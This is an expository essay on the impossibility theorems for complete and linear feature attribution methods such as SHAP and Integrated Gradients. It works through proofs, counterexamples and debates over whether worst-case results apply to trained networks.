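# Feature attribution impossibility theorems: do worst-case proofs tell us anything about trained networks?

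## What does a feature attribution say about a model?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Any trained model is a function f that takes p numbers, the features x = (x_1, …, x_p), and returns an output such as a price or a probability. An attribution method takes f and one example x and returns a score for each feature as a measure of how much that feature contributed to the output for x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, list clinical trials, alarms in intensive care, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding among the areas where researchers rely on such scores.

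In an example from the chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000. The attribution splits the €10,000 difference among the features: the nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area of 50 m² +€10,000, the second-floor location €0, and the ban on cats −€50,000. The owner may want to know what the model would predict for the same apartment if cats were allowed, or if it had five more square metres. The scores don't give this directly, and much of the argument over feature attribution is about whether it can be inferred from them.

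### How the methods compute their scores

The plain gradient is the simplest method. The score of feature j is the slope of the output as that feature moves a hair from its value in the example while the others stay put:

φ_j = ∂f/∂x_j, evaluated at x

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the gradient can be zero even when the feature has affected the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

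To credit the feature with that rise one needs a starting point, and this is the baseline: a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the example and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

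φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example above, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the baseline is usually a distribution of inputs, commonly the training data. Draw a random input X from it, then switch its features one at a time, in random order, to the values they have in x. Each switch moves the output. The SHAP score of feature j is the average move when its turn comes, over all orders and all draws:

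φ_j = Σ_S ( |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) · E[ f(x_S, x_j, X_rest) − f(x_S, X_j, X_rest) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. This is the marginal version of SHAP, in which features not yet switched keep their values from the random draw, even if those values are implausible alongside the switched ones. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, which fills in the missing features with values that fit the known ones and is harder to compute. Bilodeau and colleagues call the marginal version the most common in practice, and their proof covers that version.

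Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues take f(x_1, x_2) = min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an example at (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the example. SHAP gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched to its example value, whichever feature that is. They thought it "somewhat subjective" which result to prefer. But the model has a definite slope at (1, 3). It is zero in x_2, so a small change to x_2 doesn't affect the output, even though SHAP gives x_2 half the credit.

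Tests of these ideas also often use LIME and SmoothGrad. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model, typically linear, to the behaviour of f near x and using its coefficients as scores. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of x.

### Completeness and linearity

No one knows the correct attributions for a model, so it is hard to show that one method is better than another. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the model and artefacts of altering the model's inputs. They instead turned to axioms, which are properties that any sensible method should have. Two of these axioms matter for the impossibility proof.

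Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the gap between the output for the example and the average output over the baseline:

φ_1 + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

With a single baseline input, the last term is f(x′). The apartment scores satisfy completeness because they sum to −€10,000. Integrated Gradients satisfies it only if f is smooth enough along the line. ReLU networks have kinks, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the condition in the original paper was too weak. Sundararajan and colleagues saw completeness as a sanity check on the accounting, most useful when the numeric output itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that completeness lets us read each score as a portion of the change in output, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023)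 says it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. These are real benefits, but they concern the total, which depends on the output at a baseline that may be far from the example.

Linearity in the broad sense, from Sundararajan and colleagues, means that a weighted sum of two models receives the same weighted sum of their attributions. Since a random forest's prediction is an average over many decision trees, one can compute its scores tree by tree and average them. Bilodeau and colleagues need only a narrower form, which concerns additive models, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p), with no interactions between features. In these models, the score of feature j must equal the score that f_j would receive on its own.

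SHAP was also attractive because it came with a uniqueness theorem, which makes a method look like the right answer rather than one option among several. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of scores in their class of additive explanations is complete (they say "locally accurate"), gives missing features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has decided how to evaluate the model with some of its features absent. The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP do this differently and can give different scores.

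Put completeness and the narrow form of linearity together and, for additive models, there is no freedom left. Linearity reduces the score of feature j to the score of f_j alone; f_j has only one feature, so by completeness that feature must take the entire gap:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

Given the same baseline, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other complete and linear method return exactly these scores.

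### Scores and slopes

A linear model is the easiest additive model to check by hand. For f(x) = w·x, each f_j is w_j x_j, and the formula becomes

φ_j = w_j (x_j − mean of x_j)

Suppose w_j = 2 and an example's value for the feature is one unit below the mean. Its SHAP score is −2, yet raising the feature by one unit raises the output by 2, as it does everywhere. An example at the mean scores 0, and its output also rises by 2 per unit. Both scores are correct because each compares its example with the baseline. If a model's output rises with income, an applicant with below-average income gets a lower output than average. The slope instead measures the effect of changing the applicant's income from its current value.

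Changing the baseline can flip the sign of a feature's score, even if the model and the example stay the same. If the feature's mean is 5 and its value is 4, its score is −2 against the mean and +8 against a baseline of zero.

A user who knows that a model is linear can recover its slope from a SHAP score by dividing the score by the feature's difference from its mean. Here, −2 divided by −1 gives the slope of 2. (The division fails if the feature is at its mean.) This works because a linear model's average slope between the baseline and the example is also its slope at the example. For a curved function, the two can differ. Take f(x) = 4x − x², with a baseline of 0 and an example at x = 3. The output rises from 0 to 3, so the score is +3 and the average slope is +1, but the curve peaks at x = 2 and its slope at the example is −2. The feature's score is positive even though lowering the feature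 slightly would raise the output.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) drew the same distinction years before the impossibility theorem. It calls slopes "local" attributions and comparisons with a baseline "global" ones. Its example is a model of a saver's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the sums placed in two investments. If the saver has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, then against a baseline of zero the first contributes 1,050 and the second 500. The first investment therefore has the larger global attribution and accounts for most of the capital. The second has the larger local attribution, so the next euro should go there, where it adds 10 to the capital rather than 1.05.

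### What users ask of the scores

People who consult an attribution often want to act on it, so they want to know how the model's output changes near the example. Bilodeau and colleagues define a model's local behaviour as how f behaves when feature j varies from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, for a small radius δ, while the other features stay fixed. Two practical tasks depend on this local behaviour.

Recourse is the task of finding which way to move a feature to improve a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher or a lower value would help. Formally, the task is to determine whether the model's average output is larger over values just above x_j or over values just below it.

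The other task is to detect spurious features, which the model ought to ignore. For example, if some X-rays carry a hospital's watermark, the user wants to know whether the predicted probability of disease responds to those pixels. Formally, the user must distinguish a model whose output stays constant as the feature moves through the range from one whose output shifts by at least ε. The answer depends on the function the model computes, not on medical facts. Separately, *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and even the gradient for giving non-zero scores to variables with no statistical association to the target. But a model can use such a variable, and a non-zero score then correctly describes the model.

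Published work easily blurs the two kinds of question. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* computes Shapley values for tree-based models and says a positive attribution means that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". A reader could take this to mean that the patient's value puts the predicted risk above the baseline, which is roughly what the score measures, or that a higher value would mean a higher risk, which does not follow. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* now warns against the second reading, citing Bilodeau and colleagues. It adds that a borrower cannot use Shapley values to work out how many points a given rise in salary would add to a credit score.

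Bilodeau and colleagues take their main example from cancer research. In 2021 Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues published Trial Pathfinder in *Nature*, a tool that looks for entry criteria a clinical trial could drop. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), they used the health records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer and found that looser criteria could double the number of eligible patients without added risk. The tool emulates a trial under many combinations of criteria, computes the hazard ratio for each combination (the death rate in the treatment group relative to that in the comparison group), and gives every criterion a Shapley value. They wrote that values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility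 criteria*, which later applied the tool to nine multiple-myeloma trials, interprets these values in nearly the same way, but with "no significant effect" instead of "no effect".

However, a Shapley value is an average, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a trial has two possible criteria, A and B, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither, 0.75 with A alone, 0.70 with B alone and 0.75 with both. Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.05 and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.05, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria lowers the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.70.

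Nothing suggests that such cancelling distorted the lung-cancer result, and the theorem fits the case poorly. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, but the "features" here are criteria that are switched on or off, and the "model" is a survival analysis rather than a trained network. The myeloma team also recomputed the hazard ratio for the patients who met the relaxed criteria, a direct check that doesn't depend on interpreting a Shapley value. The example does show that researchers have taken a near-zero score to mean "no effect" in work on who may enter a cancer trial.

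It is disputed whether that habit is unsafe for neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, once the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at questions about local behaviour. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class. But the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including those on which a test does worst, and trained networks are a small part of the class. Bilodeau and colleagues grant that structure in the data or the learning algorithm could make the scores more useful in practice. A defender of SHAP can therefore accept the proof and keep using it. Critics answer that somebody would first have to show that training avoids the models on which such tests fail, since a user who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind of model they came from.

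## What does the impossibility theorem prove, and how?

Bilodeau and colleagues posted their proof in December 2022 and published the final version in *PNAS* in January 2024. A SHAP or Integrated Gradients score depends on the model's output across the whole baseline, whereas recourse and spurious features depend only on its output in a small region around the example. Someone who can freely change the model outside that region can therefore give it any score without changing the behaviour the user wants to know about.

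### Scores as evidence in a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an attribution as running a hypothesis test. The user knows the example x, the baseline, the radius δ and the model class, but not which model in the class produced the scores. The test is between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x. For a loan applicant, the null hypothesis might be that the output falls as income rises near x, and the alternative that it rises. A test is any rule h that takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null, a number between 0 and 1. One such rule concludes that the output rises if the score for income is positive, so h = 1 for positive scores and h = 0 for all others. Another would be a classifier trained on all p scores.

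Two numbers measure how good a test is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h over all models for which the null is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h over all models for which the alternative is true

In medicine, sensitivity and specificity are averages. The sensitivity of a screening test, for example, is the share of ill patients it detects. In the theorem, both are worst cases over models, so a single model on which the test always errs can reduce either to zero.

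A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A biased coin that comes up "rises" with probability q, whatever the scores are, has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q. That is random guessing, and the two figures always add up to 1. Theorem 3.3 is the statement that no test based on complete and linear scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It holds for every test h, however clever, as long as the baseline and the model class meet two conditions that come up below.

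One pair of models is enough to prove the inequality. Suppose one model's output falls near x, another model's output rises there, and the two have identical scores. The test depends only on the scores, so h takes the same value q for both. The rising model limits the test's sensitivity to at most q, and the falling model limits its specificity to at most 1 − q.

### A line and a V with the same score

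In a simple case, the model f has one feature, the baseline is spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the example is at x = 0.5. The neighbourhood has a radius of 0.1, so it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Because there is only one feature, every complete method gives it the same score, f(0.5) minus the average of f over the baseline.

The first model is the falling line f(t) = −(t − 0.5). Its output at the example is 0 and its average is 0.5, so the score is −0.5.

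The second model rises through the example. Let f(t) = t − 0.5 for every t above 0.4, and below 0.4 attach another straight piece with a slope s, to be chosen later. The two pieces meet at t = 0.4, where f = −0.1. The average over the baseline is

E[f(X)] = ½ ∫ from −1 to 0.4 of (−0.1 + s(t − 0.4)) dt + ½ ∫ from 0.4 to 1 of (t − 0.5) dt

= ½ (−0.14 − 0.98s) + ½ (0.12)

= −0.01 − 0.49s

Since f(0.5) = 0, the score is

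φ = 0.01 + 0.49s

The slope s has no effect between 0.4 and 0.6, but changing it can raise or lower the score without limit. Setting φ = −0.5 gives s = −51/49, or about −1.04. The result is a lopsided V with its lowest point at 0.4. It has the same score as the falling line, but it rises at the example.

Both models also predict 0 at the example and average 0.5 over the baseline, so a user who knows the prediction and the average output as well as the score still can't separate them. Nor is the V a strange or complicated model. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units computes it:

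f(t) = −0.1 + ReLU(t − 0.4) + (51/49) · ReLU(0.4 − t)

The same two units, with different output weights, compute the falling line as 0.1 − ReLU(t − 0.4) + ReLU(0.4 − t). Bilodeau and colleagues make the general point that for every model on which a test is correct, there is an equally simple model on which it is wrong.

### The general construction

The same method works for any local behaviour and any number of features. The function g describes how the output changes as feature j moves through the neighbourhood, from a = x_j − δ to x_j + δ, with the other features fixed at their values in x.

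First, keep g exactly as it is inside the neighbourhood. Above the neighbourhood, continue it in any fixed way, for instance as a flat line. Below it, attach a straight piece of slope s that starts from the value g(a). This gives a function f_j of feature j alone. By completeness its score is f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], which works out as

φ_j = c + w·s, where w = E[max(a − X_j, 0)]

Here c is the score f_j would get if the attached piece were flat. The weight w is the share of the baseline below the neighbourhood, multiplied by that share's average distance from the neighbourhood's lower edge. In the example, 70% of the baseline lies below 0.4, at an average distance of 0.7, so w is the 0.49 in the formula. Setting s = (φ_j − c)/w gives f_j any target score φ_j.

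The division requires w to be above zero, which is why the first assumption is that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood. (If all of that weight lies above the neighbourhood, the adjustable piece goes on that side instead.) This assumption nearly always holds when the training data serve as the baseline and δ is small. An exception is a black pixel in an image compared with an all-black baseline. The pixel's value equals its baseline value, so its Integrated Gradients score is 0 whatever the model does, which makes the score useless regardless of the theorem.

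The less of the baseline's weight lies outside, the more extreme the counterexample has to be. If the baseline in the example covered only [0.39, 0.61], the attached piece would need a slope of about −2,200 to bring the score to −0.5. With a baseline covering [−1, 1], a slope of about −1 is enough.

The second assumption is that, for any local behaviour that occurs in the model class, the class also contains models that share this behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it as piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks satisfy this assumption. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that they compute only continuous piecewise linear functions, and that a deep enough network can compute any such function. According to *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), ⌈log₆((d + 1)/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers suffice for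 d inputs. That is two layers for up to 11 inputs, and six for the 3,072 numbers in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. The models in the proof need only one hidden layer, which can compute any sum of one-feature piecewise linear functions with roughly one unit for each change of slope.

The last step is to build a one-feature function for each of the other features in the same way, with its chosen score, and add all the functions together. By linearity, each feature keeps the score it gets in its own function. The finished model therefore has the chosen behaviour near x and the chosen scores for all p features. This proves Theorem 3.4, that any local behaviour can go together with any scores. Theorem 3.3 follows because a falling model and a rising model can then have the same scores.

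This step needs the narrow form of linearity. Under the broad form, a method could divide f(x) − E[f(X)] equally among the features and still be complete and linear, while crediting features that the model ignores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) lists a separate axiom against this, under which a feature with no effect on the model's output scores zero.

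Theorem 3.4 has a consequence that is harsher than the inequality in Theorem 3.3. If every score can occur with every behaviour, then a test's sensitivity is simply the smallest value that h takes for any scores, and its specificity is 1 minus the largest value. So

specificity + sensitivity = 1 − (largest h − smallest h)

The sum reaches 1 only if h is constant, meaning the test ignores the scores. The rule that a positive score means a rising output has a sensitivity of 0 because it is wrong about the V. Its specificity is also 0 because it is wrong about the upside-down V, which falls at the example but scores +0.5. A fair coin gets ½ for each. By this measure, any test that uses the scores does worse than a coin toss. But the measure counts only the models in the class on which a test does worst, so it doesn't show how often the rule would be right on the others.

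Limiting how steep a model can be rules out some combinations of behaviour and score, but it does not break the construction. Bilodeau and colleagues note that piecewise linear functions with bounded slopes are enough for their result. For instance, when s = −1/49, the rising model scores exactly 0. The same model turned upside down falls at the example but also scores 0, so a test that uses only the score cannot tell the two apart. Neither has a slope steeper than 1 anywhere.

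### Why additive counterexamples matter

Every model in the construction is additive. Trained networks are full of interactions between features, but using additive models makes the result harder to dismiss, because SHAP works best on them. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "prime example" of a class where SHAP should count as successful. The failure therefore can't come from interactions, correlated features or errors in estimating the scores. The −0.5 for the V is the correct SHAP value and means that the output is 0.5 below average, but it doesn't show which way the output moves when the input changes.

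Models with interactions separate scores from local behaviour too, by a different route. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses one formula when feature 6 is negative and another when it is positive:

f(x) = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 if x_6 < 0, and a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 if x_6 > 0

When an example has x_6 below zero, the model ignores features 3 and 4, so small changes to them don't affect its output. Yet SHAP gives feature 3 a score of K·a_3(x_3 − mean of x_3), where K is proportional to the share of the data in which x_6 is positive. This happens because SHAP switches features in random order. In half of the orders, feature 3 changes before feature 6, while x_6 still has its value from the random draw, which may be positive. If x_6 is positive in half of the data, K is ¼. Amoukou and Brunel assume independent features and exact computation, so the scores again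 contain no error.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues state as corollaries that no test based on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat guessing, either at recourse or at identifying spurious features.

Four versions of the one-feature model cover both tasks. All of them use the baseline on [−1, 1] and the example at 0.5.

| Output for t above 0.4 | Slope for t below 0.4 | Behaviour between 0.4 and 0.6 | Score |
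|---|---|---|---|
| −(t − 0.5) | −1 | falls by 0.2 | −0.5 |
| t − 0.5 | −51/49 | rises by 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −50/49 | constant | −0.5 |
| t − 0.5 | −1/49 | rises by 0.2 | 0 |

Someone looking for recourse cannot tell from a score of −0.5 whether to raise or lower the feature. If the feature is a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the output of one of the three models with that score doesn't react to small changes in it at all, although −0.5 looks like proof that it does. The last row is more dangerous for an auditor, because the model's output moves by 0.2 across the neighbourhood while the score of 0 suggests that the model doesn't use the watermark.

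"Constant" here means constant within the neighbourhood. The model in the third row does use its feature further out, for values below 0.4. A larger δ would better suit an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a watermark anywhere. The theorem still applies as long as part of the baseline remains outside the neighbourhood.

### When the plain gradient does better

The plain gradient can answer questions about local behaviour better than the methods that were meant to improve on it. Proposition 3.5 of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that the plain gradient succeeds when the task concerns a small enough neighbourhood, and Proposition 3.6 shows that complete and linear methods still fail on such a task.

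In the one-feature example, the gradient is −1 for the falling line and +1 for the V, so its sign gives the right answer for both. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help SHAP. With a radius of 0.1, the left-hand piece of the V needs a slope of −1.04 to bring the score to −0.5. As the radius goes to zero, the required slope becomes slightly gentler, approaching −7/9 (about −0.78), because more of the baseline is available for adjusting the score.

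However, Proposition 3.5 is weaker in practice than it may sound. Its proof fixes the model before choosing δ, so how small δ must be depends on the model, which the user doesn't know. For example, f(t) = −t + 0.01·sin(200t) is a falling line with a fine ripple. Its slope at t = 0 is +1, but it falls by about 0.1 between t = 0 and t = 0.1, because the ripple never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. Using the gradient to advise a change of 0.1 would therefore tell the applicant to move in the wrong direction.

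Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of models that remain possible. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. They prove that the gradient is not informative over the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, because one can bend any function in the class in a tiny region around x to give it the required gradient there, while leaving it almost unchanged everywhere else. This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.5, because the gradient still describes the model close to x. But without further knowledge, nobody can tell how far that description extends.

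Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if they are bounded in size and cannot change faster than some rate β, which limits the function's curvature. For one feature, if the slope at x is m, it keeps its sign for at least a distance of |m|/β. If the slope is 2 and changes by at most 10 per unit, the output is certain to keep rising for another 0.2. The rippled line's slope can change by as much as 400 per unit, so its slope of +1 guarantees a rise over a distance of only 0.0025.

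### What the theorem does not cover

Linear models are exempt because a straight line that rises near x rises everywhere, so no part of it can be adjusted separately. A nearly straight curve is almost as constrained. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity in the broad sense and the axiom about unused features gives the slope at x times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. For one feature and a single baseline at distance D, an elementary calculation limits the remainder to M·D²/2, where M bounds the second derivative. If the score is larger in size than this limit, it determines the sign of the slope. This condition is demanding. For the curve 4x − x², with a baseline of 0 and an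 example at 3, M is 2 and the limit is 9, but the score is 3 and the slope is negative.

Decision trees fall outside the second assumption as stated, because their output moves in flat steps and they have no sloping pieces to attach. But they can have the same problem. In the one-feature example, if a tree raised a flat step below 0.4, the score would drop by 0.7 times the increase, with no change near the example. Günther and colleagues similarly find that, under their own definition, SHAP scores are not informative over decision trees of unlimited depth, or over additive models made up of such trees. SHAP scores are informative for trees whose depth has a known limit, but this means only that they narrow down the possible models to some degree, not that they answer questions about recourse.

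Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work. This gap matters because some practitioners prefer that version. For example, *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing it, warns that marginal Shapley values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. The proof fails for conditional SHAP at the linearity step. Suppose a model is f(x) = x_1, and in the data x_2 always equals x_1, with a mean of 0. For the example (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives scores of 1 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives ½ and ½, because either feature reveals the other's value. Feature 2 thus gets credit although the model never uses it, and its score is no longer the score of its own function.

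Switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem in general. Amoukou and Brunel note that the two versions of SHAP are the same when the features are independent, so the theorem covers conditional SHAP in that case. With only one feature there is nothing to condition on, so the V is a counterexample for both versions. It remains open whether dependence between features could ever make conditional scores a reliable guide to local behaviour.

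The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not both complete and linear. Besides the plain gradient, these include SmoothGrad and LIME, which need not satisfy completeness. More recently, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a method to rank a language model's internal components by how much they matter for a chosen behaviour. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to it because the method learns an ordering, which doesn't change if one adds a constant to every score, and because it optimises the practitioner's own objective directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. Both points are fair, but a method outside the theorem's scope may still fail, so it has to be tested on the task in question before it can be trusted.

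The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that aren't about local behaviour, such as how the gap between a prediction and the average divides among the features of an additive model. Loose summaries can hide this limit. Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe the theorem as showing that, under very general assumptions, one can't conclude from a large positive score that a feature is important for the prediction. That is right if "important" means that the output would change when the feature moves slightly, but the theorem doesn't rule out concluding that the feature accounts for part of the difference from the baseline.

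Finally, the theorem is about the scores for one example. Scores for two neighbouring examples can contain much more information, because subtracting one from the other cancels the average output, which is the same for both. The V and the falling line both score −0.5 at t = 0.5, but at 0.6 the V scores −0.4 and the falling line scores −0.6, so the second score tells them apart. But the difference between the two scores is f(0.6) − f(0.5), which the user could have found by running the model twice, without an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that tests which query the model directly in this way can beat random guessing.

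## Does failure on the worst model mean failure on most models?

The theorem's sensitivity and specificity are infima, or lowest values, and a lowest value carries no information about how many models come near it.

A class of 1,000 models illustrates this, with the baseline still spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the example still at 0.5. Of these models, 999 are straight lines f(t) = m·t, each with a different nonzero slope m. Some slopes are positive, others are negative, and one is −1. The remaining model is the V from the proof of Theorem 3.3, which rises at the example but scores −0.5.

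A line of this kind averages 0 over the baseline, so its score is m/2, which has the same sign as its slope. The rule "a positive score means a rising output" is therefore right on all 999 lines and wrong only on the V, an accuracy of 99.9%. Its specificity is 1 because every falling model has a negative score. Its sensitivity is 0 because one rising model, the V, also has a negative score. These add up to 1, the same as for flipping a biased coin without looking at the scores. No other rule based on the scores would give a higher sum, because the V and the line with slope −1 have the same score.

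Suppose we keep the line with slope −1 and the original V, but replace the other 998 lines with V-shapes that also rise at the example and have negative scores. The rule is now right on one model in 1,000, but its specificity is still 1 and its sensitivity is still 0, so the theorem's two figures are the same whether the rule nearly always works or nearly always fails.

### Three readings of the theorem

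Under the worst-case reading, attributions succeed only if they are guaranteed to work for every model in the class, and in general they aren't. The best argument for this standard is that the counterexamples are ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that every model on which a test is correct has an equally simple counterpart on which it is wrong. A loan applicant also faces a single model, so if the lender happens to use the V, correct attributions on the 999 lines don't help the applicant.

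But every model on which a test is wrong also has an equally simple counterpart on which it is right. Because the class of models is infinite, we can't calculate from these pairs how often the test fails without first deciding how likely each model is. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't imply that the test is usually wrong.

On the typical-case reading, attributions should be judged on the models that training on real data tends to produce. A defender of SHAP can then treat the V as a rare exception. This defence requires only that the counterexamples be rare, so they can still be possible and even simple. It's true that the proof chooses the slope of the left-hand piece only to reach a target score, whereas a training algorithm chooses it to fit data. But training may still produce such a model by accident, and the defence needs evidence of how often that happens, which the theorem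 does not provide.

Under the limits-of-inference reading, the theorem means that someone who knows only the model class and the scores is not justified in concluding anything from the scores about local behaviour. This is closest to how Bilodeau and colleagues describe the result, since they write about what a user cannot conclude. Their abstract says that complete and linear methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing", and their poster says "may be no better than random guessing". Neither phrase is a claim about how often the methods fail.

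In the example of the 1,000 models, the distinction matters even to someone who cares about averages. Suppose a user knows that all 1,000 are equally likely and sees a score of −0.5. Only two models have that score, and one rises while the other falls, so the chance that the output is falling is 50%. With any other score the user can be certain. The rule is 99.9% accurate overall, but that doesn't help a user who sees −0.5.

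The proof supports the limits-of-inference reading, but only narrowly, because what a user may conclude depends on what the user already knows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a user knows only that the model is a polynomial of unknown degree, its output and gradient at x rule out nothing about its values at any finite list of other inputs, because some polynomial matches both and takes any given values at those inputs. A user who knows that the degree is 1 can work out the whole model from the same output and gradient. In practice, hardly anyone who computes a SHAP score knows only the model class. They usually also know what data the model was trained on and how accurate it is, but how much more this lets them conclude is an open question.

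### The analogy with statistical tests

Bilodeau and colleagues defend using the worst case by comparing it with classical statistics, where a test also has to be valid for every model that the null hypothesis allows. For example, suppose a researcher uses a t-test to check whether the mean of some normally distributed measurements is above zero. At the 5% level, the test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every normal distribution whose mean is zero or less, whatever its spread. The researcher doesn't have to say which of these distributions is likely. In the theorem's terms, the test has a specificity of 0.95.

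Sensitivity is harder to compare. If the alternative is any mean above zero, it includes means so close to zero that the t-test, one of the most widely used tests in science, detects them barely more than 5% of the time. Its worst-case sensitivity is then 0.05, which adds up to 1 with its specificity of 0.95. By the theorem's measure, the t-test is therefore no better than random guessing.

Statisticians deal with this by requiring a test to detect only effects of at least a certain size. With 25 measurements and a mean at least half a standard deviation above zero, the t-test detects the effect roughly 80% of the time, so the sum rises to about 1.75. A size requirement doesn't help with attributions, because one can make the V rise a hundred times more steeply at the example and then adjust its left-hand piece until the score is −0.5 again. More data doesn't help either, because the scores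 in the proof are already exact. The theorem's failure therefore isn't limited to small effects, as the t-test's is, so the comparison understates the problem here.

The choice of class is harder to defend by analogy. The t-test's guarantee depends on the researcher's assumption that distributions are normal. A different kind of measurement might usually come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, but equal −2,000,000 once in a million times. Its true mean would be about −1. Only about one in 40,000 samples of size 25 would contain the rare value, and almost all the others would look like strong evidence of a positive mean. If a test had to be valid for distributions like this one, researchers could almost never use it to conclude that ordinary data have a positive mean. They use the t-test anyway, because they think such distributions are rare in their field or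 have reasons to rule them out.

Statistical practice therefore supports both demanding validity for every member of a class and choosing a class small enough for a valid test to exist. The class of all continuous piecewise linear functions resembles "all distributions with a finite mean" more than it resembles "all normal distributions". Bilodeau and colleagues can reply that they picked it because it is what ReLU networks can compute, not because it is difficult. A defender who wants a smaller class has to say what it is and why the trained network belongs to it, just as a researcher who runs a t-test on skewed data has to explain why the test still works.

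### What happens on average

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages. Proposition 3.10 concerns one-feature models of the form

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They show that the sign of a complete score can disagree with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

The calculation is short. Take the example at x = 1 and a baseline with mean 0. The slope at the example is n·a − 1, so the output rises there if a is greater than 1/n. The score is

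φ = f(1) − E[f(X)] = a·(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1

When E[Xⁿ] is below 1, the score is positive if a is greater than 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]). If a is between the two thresholds, the output rises but the score is negative.

With n = 2 and a baseline variance of ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 2. A standard normal variable falls between them 28.6% of the time. As the power increases, with a baseline strictly between −1 and 1, the thresholds approach 0 and 1, and the rate approaches 34%.

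The score generally contains an extra term, +E[X], which vanishes only if the baseline's mean is 0. The proof drops this term, but the proposition does not state the condition. With a single baseline input of 0.8, and again with n = 2, the score becomes positive at a = 0.56 instead of 2, and the rate of wrong signs drops to 2%. This is expected because the curve has little room to bend between 0.8 and 1, so its average slope there is close to its slope at the example.

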